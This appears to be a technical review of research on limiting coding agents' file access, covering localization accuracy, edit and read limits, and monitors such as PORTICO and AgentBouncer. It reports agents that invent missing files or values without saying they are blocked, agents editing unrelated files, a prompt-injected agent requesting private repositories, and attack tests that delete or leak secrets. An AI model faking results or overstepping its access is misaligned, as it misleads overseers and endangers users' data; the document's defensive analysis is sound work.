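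The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-5.4 alone wrote the patches or the results are an average over GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. The average is more likely, because 150 runs cannot produce a rate of 59.7%, but 179 successes in 300 runs would give that rate.

CoSIL's near tie with the core is the most useful result for anyone designing a limit. CoSIL found fewer of the core files than Claude Code did, but it returns whole files, so the patching agent saw about five times as many of the core lines. Limiting an agent to whole files therefore looks safer than limiting it to line ranges, though it also shows the agent more irrelevant code. For the scikit-learn overflow bug described earlier, CoSIL returned the whole source file containing the 21-line core region, plus four files outside the core.

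Claude Code's regions contained only 15% of the core lines, yet the agent that saw only those regions resolved 48% of the tasks. This supports the earlier suspicion that the core includes a lot of code that a fix doesn't need.

OrcaLoca's result is hard to explain. Its regions touched the core in only about a third of tasks, but the agent limited to those regions resolved 45.3% of the 150 repair tasks. The search scores seem to cover all 848 benchmark tasks, so the repair tasks may have suited OrcaLoca better. Alternatively, its output may have differed between the two experiments. Differences of a few points among the other agents mean little with so few tasks.

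The experiment also has no run in which the same agent could see the whole repository, which is the most important comparison for judging a limit on reading. Strong agents with full access had solved each of these tasks at least twice, so the 59.7% success rate with the core alone may mean that hiding the rest of the repository made the agent solve fewer tasks. But the patching agent might also have failed many of these tasks with full access.

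### Missing code against surplus code

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether missing code or extra code does more damage. They showed the patching agent 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the core regions. In one version the agent saw only those regions, and in the other they filled the space left by the missing regions with random code from outside the core. They tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini on an easier and a harder set of 150 tasks.

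On the easier tasks, success stayed low until the agent saw half of the core regions, then jumped as that share rose from 50% to 75%. From 75% upwards, the random code made little difference. It lowered the resolve rate most, by seven to nine points, when the agent saw none of the core. On the harder tasks, success varied much less, presumably because the models couldn't write many of those fixes whatever they saw.

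A typical core has fewer than five regions, so going from 50% to 75% adds about one region. That region can matter a lot if a fix needs several pieces of code together. In the shop program, an agent that reads discount but not rates may identify the faulty line but not whether a rate of 15 means 15% or 1,500%.

The test of surplus code was fairly mild. At 75%, random regions filled only a quarter of the space, and at 100% there was no room for them, so the agent never had to find a complete core within a much larger body of code. Sepidband and colleagues came closer to testing this when they added about 17 import neighbours to the files that needed changing, and success did not fall. But their prompt told the model which files to edit, whereas an agent given a plain list of 18 files would have to work that out.

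These results seem to conflict with another one from Zhang and colleagues. Across their search methods, context efficiency had a correlation of 0.95 with the resolve rate. But this is weak evidence that trimming surplus code makes agents more successful, because the correlation covers everything from random regions to the core itself. BM25's output is inefficient mainly because BM25 seldom finds the right code, so its low resolve rate is little evidence of harm from surplus code.

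The correlation disappears among methods of similar quality. For the seven agents with an efficiency between 0.73 and 0.83, the correlation in the table's figures is −0.44, but seven agents are too few for this to be evidence of a relationship in either direction. Context efficiency separates methods that find relevant code from methods that don't, but it doesn't show whether trimming an already good candidate set would help. The degradation test suggests that the gain would be small and the risk of removing something necessary much larger.

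### Removing lines during a run

A less drastic way to cut surplus code is to filter it as the agent reads. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Pruner*, found that reading took up 76% of the tokens when mini-SWE-agent ran with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They added a filter between the agent and the repository. When the agent runs a command such as cat or grep, it can attach a question, such as how the program handles authentication. A small model then scores each token of the output for relevance to the question, averages the scores over each line, and returns only the lines above a threshold. Without a question, the agent gets the full output.

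On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the filter had these effects:

| Model | Resolved, no filter | Resolved, filter | Tokens per task, no filter | Tokens per task, filter | Steps, no filter | Steps, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 353 | 360 | 911,000 | 701,000 | 51.0 | 41.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 277 | 283 | 791,000 | 488,000 | 49.3 | 36.6 |

Gains of six or seven tasks are small enough to be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the agents resolved about as many tasks with 23% to 38% fewer tokens. This result doesn't apply when an agent's access is limited, because these agents chose when to filter and could always read the full file. In Yang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 had to write a patch and couldn't ask for the lines this filter had deleted. It resolved fewer issues that way than with whole files.

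How a system removes code also affects the success rate. On a random sample of 50 tasks, the agent resolved 31 without a filter, 32 with the filter, and 28 with summaries. It resolved 27 with each of the compressors LLMLingua-2 and LongCodeZip, and 25 with chunks retrieved by embedding similarity. All of these methods saved tokens, but most of them probably removed details the agent needed.

Showing an agent less of each file can also make it open more files. Wang and colleagues tested the filter on questions about three repositories, and GLM-4.6 took 29% to 41% more steps with the filter. They report that the model explored more files before answering. It still used fewer tokens, but if the goal is for an agent to read fewer files, only shortening what it sees of each one could have the opposite effect.

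### Withholding facts that the work depends on

In real repositories, researchers can only estimate which code a fix needs. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, avoided this problem by building tasks in which they knew exactly what the agent needed. Each task had eight independent parts, and each part depended on a random value stored in its own file. Four tests, hidden from the agent, checked each part. The researchers then removed some of the values, either by deleting their files or replacing the files' contents with filler of the same length.

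| Values withheld | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed out of 32 (median) | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

Each missing value caused exactly the four tests that depended on it to fail. Part of this result is built into the design, since nobody can guess a random value. But the agents also didn't let the gaps confuse them into spoiling the other parts, which the design did not guarantee.

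The steady decline is compatible with the jump in the degradation test, because the two experiments score partial work differently. An agent that lacks two of the eight values passes 24 of 32 tests here, but the same work would count as a failure on SWE-bench.

Processing more tokens didn't make up for missing information. With nothing withheld, Claude Haiku processed 5.7 million tokens to pass the same tests that Claude Opus passed with 459,000. With half of the values withheld, Haiku passed 53% of the tests and Opus passed 50%. With all of the values withheld, neither model passed any.

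The agents differed more in whether they reported the problem. When Mohammadi and colleagues withheld all eight values, they counted the runs in which the agent said that it could not proceed:

| Model and agent | Runs that reported being blocked |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus, Claude Code | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Fable, Claude Code | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet, Claude Code | 2 of 8 |
| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 1 of 8 |
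| GPT-5, Codex | 0 of 8 |
| GLM-5.2, opencode | 0 of 6 |

In the other runs, the agents guessed values, wrote placeholders or invented files. In one run, the agent created all eight missing files. If a reading limit leaves out a necessary file, the agent may present a wrong patch as correct, with no sign that the limit caused the error. However, these agents found a file missing or full of filler. More of them might stop if a message told them that a file exists but is off limits.

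Import links were a poor guide to what the agents needed in these tasks. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* reports that they recovered 40% of the known dependencies, with 40% precision. The tasks deliberately included dependencies that don't appear in the imports, so these figures aren't estimates for ordinary code. The paper also reports that in 122 runs on SWE-bench Verified, agents that had recently read a file's import neighbours before editing it were no more likely to succeed. The models may have already known those projects, or the neighbours may not have been the files that mattered.

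### Misleading files

Irrelevant code seems to do little harm when the agent can skip it. In small trials of a library migration, adding documents that the agents didn't need to open had no visible effect. Claude Code succeeded in two of three runs with or without them, and Codex in three of three with them and two of three without. When Mohammadi and colleagues put irrelevant code inside the files that the agents had to edit, Claude Code succeeded in only one of six runs and Codex in two of six. There were too few runs to be conclusive. Even if the effect is real, limiting which files an agent may read couldn't remove irrelevant code from the files it has to edit.

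A file that contains wrong instructions can make an agent's work worse. Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents a written coding standard that contradicted the working code in the same repository. In all 39 runs, the agents followed the document on every disputed point, even when the code showed the better practice. In another experiment, with ten runs per condition, the agents chose the better form every time with a correct standard, 33% of the time with no standard, and never with an outdated one. Hiding the outdated standard would therefore have improved their work. A candidate set based on relevance wouldn't necessarily exclude it, since an outdated standard can be highly relevant to the task.

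### Faulty tests and familiar code

OpenAI's audits in 2026 found broken tests in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Broken tests distort absolute resolve rates more than they distort comparisons between conditions on the same tasks. Suppose the tests for a tenth of the tasks reject every correct patch, and agents would otherwise resolve 70% of tasks in one condition and 60% in another. The measured rates would be 63% and 54%. Both are too low, but the better condition still ranks higher, and the gap shrinks only from ten points to nine.

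Some of the patches GPT-5-mini wrote for the four in ten tasks it failed when given exact locations were therefore probably correct. This problem affects Zhang and colleagues' results less, because they kept only tasks that agents had solved at least twice, which excludes tests that no patch can pass. The constructed tasks in the working-set study don't depend on these benchmarks.

Broken tests can still bias a comparison if they accept only the developers' approach. A model that is told which function the developers changed is more likely to write a similar patch, so these tests would make oracle localization look more valuable than it is.

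Models' familiarity with public code is a larger problem for experiments that hide files. Zhang and colleagues found that agents did worse on the easier tasks with a quarter of the core code than with no code. They suspect that a model without code relies on what it remembers of the project, and that a small fragment interferes with that recall.

Mohammadi and colleagues measured how much models can do from such memory alone. They asked models to carry out a migration of Pydantic, a popular Python library, without access to files or tools. In 32 of 36 runs, the models passed the same 53 of 79 tests. After the researchers renamed the library's functions and classes, 66 of 70 runs passed only 24 tests, the same ones each time. For four invented libraries, none of 154 runs met any of the 12 requirements. When the prompt included the migration rules and source files, 299 of 300 runs met at least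 nine.

A model can thus fill in some of the code that a reading limit hides if that code is public and well known, but it can fill in much less of a company's private code. A team that tests a reading limit only on SWE-bench will probably underestimate how many fixes it would prevent in the team's own repository.

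## Turning a list of likely files into a limit on access

Suppose a localization method gives the agent in the shop program a candidate set of invoice, pricing and tax, but the fault is in discount. How much damage this does depends on how firmly the system holds the agent to the set:

| Form | When the agent tries to open discount | Likely cost of the wrong set |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | The file opens | Some wasted reading |
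| Log | The file opens, and the system records the departure | The same, plus a reviewer's time |
| Request | The agent gives a reason, and a rule or a person decides | A delay, or a failed task if the answer is no |
| Hard filter | The file does not open | A failed task, or a patch in pricing that leaves the fault in place |

Giving the agent the list as a suggestion does the least harm if the list is wrong, but it doesn't prevent the agent from changing other files. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much written rules about scope restrain two agents, OpenHands and smolagents, running Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tasks were small, such as writing a function or moving it to another file. The rules lowered the share of OpenHands runs that changed an unrelated file from 15.2% to 10.7%, and hardly changed it for smolagents. Both agents also failed more of their tasks when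 given the rules.

With Progent, which checks every tool call against fixed permissions, the share of failed tasks fell from 40% to 30% for OpenHands and from 32% to 29% for smolagents. Enforcing permissions therefore doesn't have to make agents fail more often, but these limits were easy to get right because the requests named the files or the directory involved. A language model judged whether tasks succeeded, and it agreed with human annotators on only 72% of a sample.

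A log can't undo an agent's actions. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) includes a staged attack in which a tool that claims to validate patches also deletes a system file of password hashes. A monitor that reacts to events flagged the deletion and killed the process, but the file was already gone. Similarly, by the time a log shows that an agent read a password, the password is in the model's input. A log is better used for a trial, in which a team records departures from the file list for a few weeks and sees how often a hard filter would have stopped useful work.

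Letting the agent request more access allows the system to recover from a wrong set of files, provided that whoever decides on the requests can tell a good reason from a bad one. The pattern of requests can help them judge. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives an example where each grant of access uses up part of the agent's budget. Hidden instructions have hijacked an agent that is supposed to summarize an issue, and it requests one private repository per minute. Its remaining budget doesn't cover the ninth, so the owner then sees a single request for 22 private repositories, which is much easier to recognize as an attack than 22 separate prompts.

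A hard filter has to cover every way the agent can access a file. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) points out that an unrestricted shell command runs with all of the user's privileges and can read secrets or rewrite the project's history. Blocking discount in the file viewer doesn't stop the agent from reading it if the agent can still print it with `cat`.

### Limits on edits and limits on reads

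An edit limit is easier to get right. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) counts 71 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose reference patch changes two or more files. In the other 86%, the developers' fix changes only one file, so a limit that allows edits to just that file is enough.

A limit on changes is also easier to enforce than a limit on reading, because the system can check edits before anyone accepts them. The agent works on a copy of the repository, and when it submits a patch, a script compares the changed files with the candidate set. If the patch changes discount and the set contains only pricing, a reviewer can look at discount and decide whether to allow the change, without the agent losing any work. A read can't be reversed in this way, because the model has already received the text.

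Checking edits only at the end is too late for some changes, because the agent runs the code it edits. A change to a test configuration, for example, takes effect at the next test run, before any review. New files also need a separate rule, because a list of existing files can't include them. When Do and colleagues asked Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, to execute or test a function, it left behind unrequested files in 79% of runs. Most edit limits will need a scratch directory where the agent can write freely.

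### What agents may do by default

According to *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), coding agents often have broad access to their tools for a whole task, even when they need a resource for only one step. Do and colleagues found that the OpenHands file tool bundles reading with writing, so the agent keeps write access on tasks that only require reading. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenHands changed unrelated files in 30% of the runs where it should only have executed or tested a function.

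Permissions could instead depend on the task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies assign access by job role only because nobody could reset a person's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the task.

Santos-Grueiro built PORTICO, a monitor that works this way for individual files. A written contract lists what the agent may use at the start, what it may request later, and what it may never have. In the main example, the agent has to pass a timeout setting from an API file to a serialization file. It starts with the API file and its test. If it requests the serialization file, the monitor grants access until the tests pass, then withdraws it. If it requests packaging notes, the monitor denies the request.

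The clearest test used 37 small tasks that often needed a file outside the starting set, each run five times with an open 30-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Access | Tasks completed | Runs that stayed within the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 92% |
| Starting files only | 21% | 100% |
| Starting files, plus more on request | 87% | 100% |

The 100% figures follow largely from the design, because the same contract was used to set the limit and to score the runs. The completion rates are more informative. A fixed set that was too narrow stopped most of the work, and requests recovered most of the loss.

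A limit derived from localization would probably recover less. PORTICO grants only requests that the contract anticipates, regardless of the agent's stated reason, and whoever wrote the contract already knew that the serialization file might matter. If a ranking leaves out discount, no rule would grant access to it, so a person or another program would have to judge the request when the agent makes it.

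Withdrawing access also lowered the completion rate. In a further 42 combinations of contract and model on real Python projects, PORTICO completed 31, while a version that never withdrew a grant completed all 42. Withdrawing permission to edit may be worth that loss, but withdrawing permission to read gains much less, since the file's text may still be in the model's input.

Joos and Pradel's monitor, AgentBouncer, relies more on judgement. It intercepts system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file or start a process. Fixed rules handle the common cases, and a language model judges the rest by how necessary and how safe each call looks for the task. The less necessary a call seems, the surer the model must be that it is safe. The agent resolved about as many benign tasks with the monitor as without it (72.9% against 71.5%), and attacks succeeded in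 10.6% of cases instead of 99.4%. The monitor added 47 seconds and $0.0036 per task.

A candidate set could help determine what is necessary, but AgentBouncer doesn't use one. AgentBouncer is designed to prevent harm, and its definition of harm doesn't include reading irrelevant source files.

No published experiment appears to have enforced a localization-based limit on a working agent while letting it request more access. PORTICO's agents could request more, but people wrote the limits. Zhang and colleagues derived their limits from search methods, but the agent that wrote the patches could not request hidden code. It is therefore unknown how often an agent would request the right file and how often an approver would agree.

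### The chance that nothing is missing

A recall figure for single files makes a limit look safer than it is. Suppose a candidate set contains each needed file with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If a task needs n files, the chance that the set has all of them is

coverage = 0.9ⁿ

which gives 90% for one file, 81% for two, 66% for four and 43% for eight. Four is close to the average of 4.3 files in the core that Zhang and colleagues derived from successful runs. To have all four files in 95% of tasks, the set would need a recall of 98.7% for each one.

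Stronger agents may need fewer files. *RepoMirage* (2026) reports that GPT-5 opened an average of 2.15 files in the SWE-bench Verified tasks it resolved. It opened a single file in 53.8% of these tasks and no more than three in 88%. If GPT-5 needed every file it opened, a list with a per-file recall of 0.9 would still include every needed file in at most 84% of these tasks.

In practice, misses are rarely independent. A vague bug report makes every needed file harder to find, and a graph search that starts in the wrong place may miss them all. For tasks that need four files, the same per-file recall of 0.9 is compatible with quite different coverage:

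| How the misses fall | Tasks with all four files |
|---|---|
| Never more than one per task | 60% |
| Independently | 66% |
| Mostly in the hardest fifth of tasks | 76% |
| All four files together or none | 90% |

The third row assumes that the method finds each file with probability 0.98 in the easier tasks and 0.58 in the hardest fifth.

If a given number of missed files is concentrated in a few tasks, more tasks have every file they need, but the agent has a harder time recovering in those few. An agent missing one of four files may be led to it by the other three and can then request it specifically, but an agent missing all four may not know what to ask for.

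Combining methods also helps less when their misses are correlated. If two methods each miss a file 10% of the time and their misses are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. If they always miss the same files, the combined set still misses it 10% of the time.

### Choosing a size from past fixes

A team can avoid guessing about independence by testing the ranking on its own past bugs and noting where the last changed file comes in each list. That position is the size of the smallest set that would have allowed the developers' fix. Suppose 99 past fixes in a project give these positions:

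| Position of the last changed file | Fixes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 52 |
| 2–5 | 25 | 77 |
| 6–12 | 13 | 90 |
| 13–60 | 5 | 95 |
| Not in the ranking | 4 | 99 |

To cover 90% of future fixes, the team takes the 90th smallest position, which is 12 if the third group reaches the end of its range. If the next bug resembles the old ones, its position is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100, so the chance that it is no worse than the 90th is at least 90%. This method, called conformal prediction, needs no assumption about how misses cluster within a task.

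A limit that covers 95% of fixes would have to allow up to 60 files. No limit can cover 99%, because the ranking never lists some of the changed files, such as templates or settings files.

The 90% is an average over possible samples of past bugs. With only 99 bugs in the sample, the true coverage of a limit of 12 could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 95%. Coverage can also drop after a large reorganization of the code, or if the team starts giving the agent a different kind of work. Even when overall coverage is 90%, the limit can nearly always fail for one group of bugs, such as configuration errors.

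A read limit is harder to calibrate because a project's history records what developers changed but not what they read. The team could replay old bugs with an unrestricted agent and use the files it opened in successful runs, though this would make the limit looser than necessary. The team could also remove files one at a time and see whether the agent still succeeds, but this needs care when permissions overlap. *Aletheia* (2026), a method for testing whether the permissions behind a coding agent's instructions are minimal, notes that removing one read permission may change nothing if another still covers the same directory.

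Coverage doesn't measure how much unnecessary access a limit allows. An ordinary run doesn't reveal this either, because the system only decides on files the agent tries to open. *Ajar* (2026) generates additional possible actions at points along a run, labels each as needed or not, and checks whether the defence would allow it. For the shop, this would mean checking whether the limit lets the agent open auth, even if the agent never tried to.

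### Files that several models opened

For each task in SWE-bench Verified, Kim and colleagues built a candidate set of the files that at least N of six models had opened in their own runs. The six were GPT-5-mini and five Qwen3 models. They didn't use the reference patch or anything from GPT-5, the model they wanted to help, to build the set.

| Models that must agree | Precision | Recall | Tasks with at least one changed file in the set |
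|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.2% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 52.4% | 94.2% | 97.3% |
| 4 | 66.8% | 91.5% | 92.4% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 86.2% | 82.4% |

The last column covers the tasks in which GPT-5 itself had opened a changed file, because the researchers wanted to replace the hint they had used in their earlier experiment to confirm that such a file was relevant. When three models agreed, the set included a changed file in 477 of 490 tasks.

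The 97.3% figure includes tasks where the set has only some of the changed files, and it excludes the ten tasks in which GPT-5 never found a changed file. It therefore overstates how often a limit based on the set would include every changed file. That share can't exceed the average recall of 94.2%, and it is about 91% to 93% if the partly covered tasks lack half of their changed files. This is still good for an edit limit, though these are famous projects that the models may have known already.

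The figures are much less informative about a read limit, because Kim and colleagues compared the set only with the files that developers changed. A precision of 52.4%, on fixes that change 1.4 files on average, suggests that the set usually has two or three files. That is fewer than the 4.3 files in Zhang and colleagues' core, so limiting reads to the set would probably leave out code that many fixes depend on.

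No one used the set to restrict an agent, either. GPT-5 could still open every file, and it only received a message when it viewed one in the set. Its resolve rate rose from 66.0% to 69.0%, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.08). It solved 39 tasks that it had failed without the messages, and failed 24 that it had solved without them. About half of the files in the set were files the developers had not changed, and Kim and colleagues think that confirming those files sometimes led GPT-5 to edit the wrong place.

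Building the set also took the six models about 268 tool calls per task in total, compared with 31 for GPT-5 alone. Fewer or better models might be enough, but each would still have to search the repository for every new bug. All six also searched without restriction, so they could already have read a password file that is hidden from GPT-5.

### Searching files that the model may not see

Finding the relevant files requires looking at the irrelevant ones, so something has to search the whole repository before access can be limited. BM25, an import graph or a coverage tool can do this on the team's own machine, without a language model, and pass on only the selected files. Neither the model nor the company that runs it then receives the other files, so this search can't expose the agent to hidden instructions in them.

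If the agent can send the search tool any query and get matching lines back, it can read the repository piece by piece, so the tool must apply the same limit as the file viewer. File paths can also reveal private information, such as a customer's name. The index is another copy of the code and needs its own protection. If an outside service computes the embeddings, the whole repository still leaves the machine.

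The tool could still help an agent whose limit is too tight. It might report that pricing calls a function defined in a file outside the set, without showing the function. The agent would then know what to request and could give a specific reason. This works only if the index links the call to the definition, and static graphs miss many such links.

### Tests and secrets

Running one test can execute hundreds of files that the agent has never opened. Those files have to be on disk where the tests run, but not where the agent works. A system can therefore keep two copies of the repository, a partial one for the agent and a complete one where a separate process applies the agent's patch and runs the tests.

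Test output can still expose the contents of files that the agent may not read. When a Python test fails, the stack trace usually quotes lines from the files involved. An agent that can write tests can also write one that opens auth and prints its contents. Returning only the names of failed tests would prevent this, but it would also remove much of the information the agent needs for debugging.

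Tests can do harm even if the agent behaves well. In one of Joos and Pradel's attack types, the repository contains harmless-looking tests that carry out the attack when the agent runs them. The agent's record shows only an ordinary test command. Limiting which files the model reads does not prevent this attack, so the test process needs its own restrictions on file and network access.

Relevance also doesn't measure how sensitive a file is. One of the earlier expansion rules for the shop's import graph reached auth from invoice, even though it skipped the links through utils. In many projects, the code with the bug directly imports a settings file that contains passwords. A good localization method may rank that file highly, and a larger candidate set is more likely to include it.

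Changing how many files the agent can access can't solve both the problem of leaving out needed files and that of including unneeded ones. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models had to infer the permissions a task needs. They left out necessary permissions and also granted unused or sensitive ones. A stricter setting would grant fewer unused or sensitive permissions but leave out more necessary ones.

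The safer approach is to keep a separate list of files that the agent cannot access, regardless of the ranking. PORTICO has rules for credential files that override any grant of access. It is safer still to keep real credentials off the machine where the agent and the tests run, since neither can then leak them. If a fix depends on the settings file, the team can provide a copy with the same setting names and dummy values.
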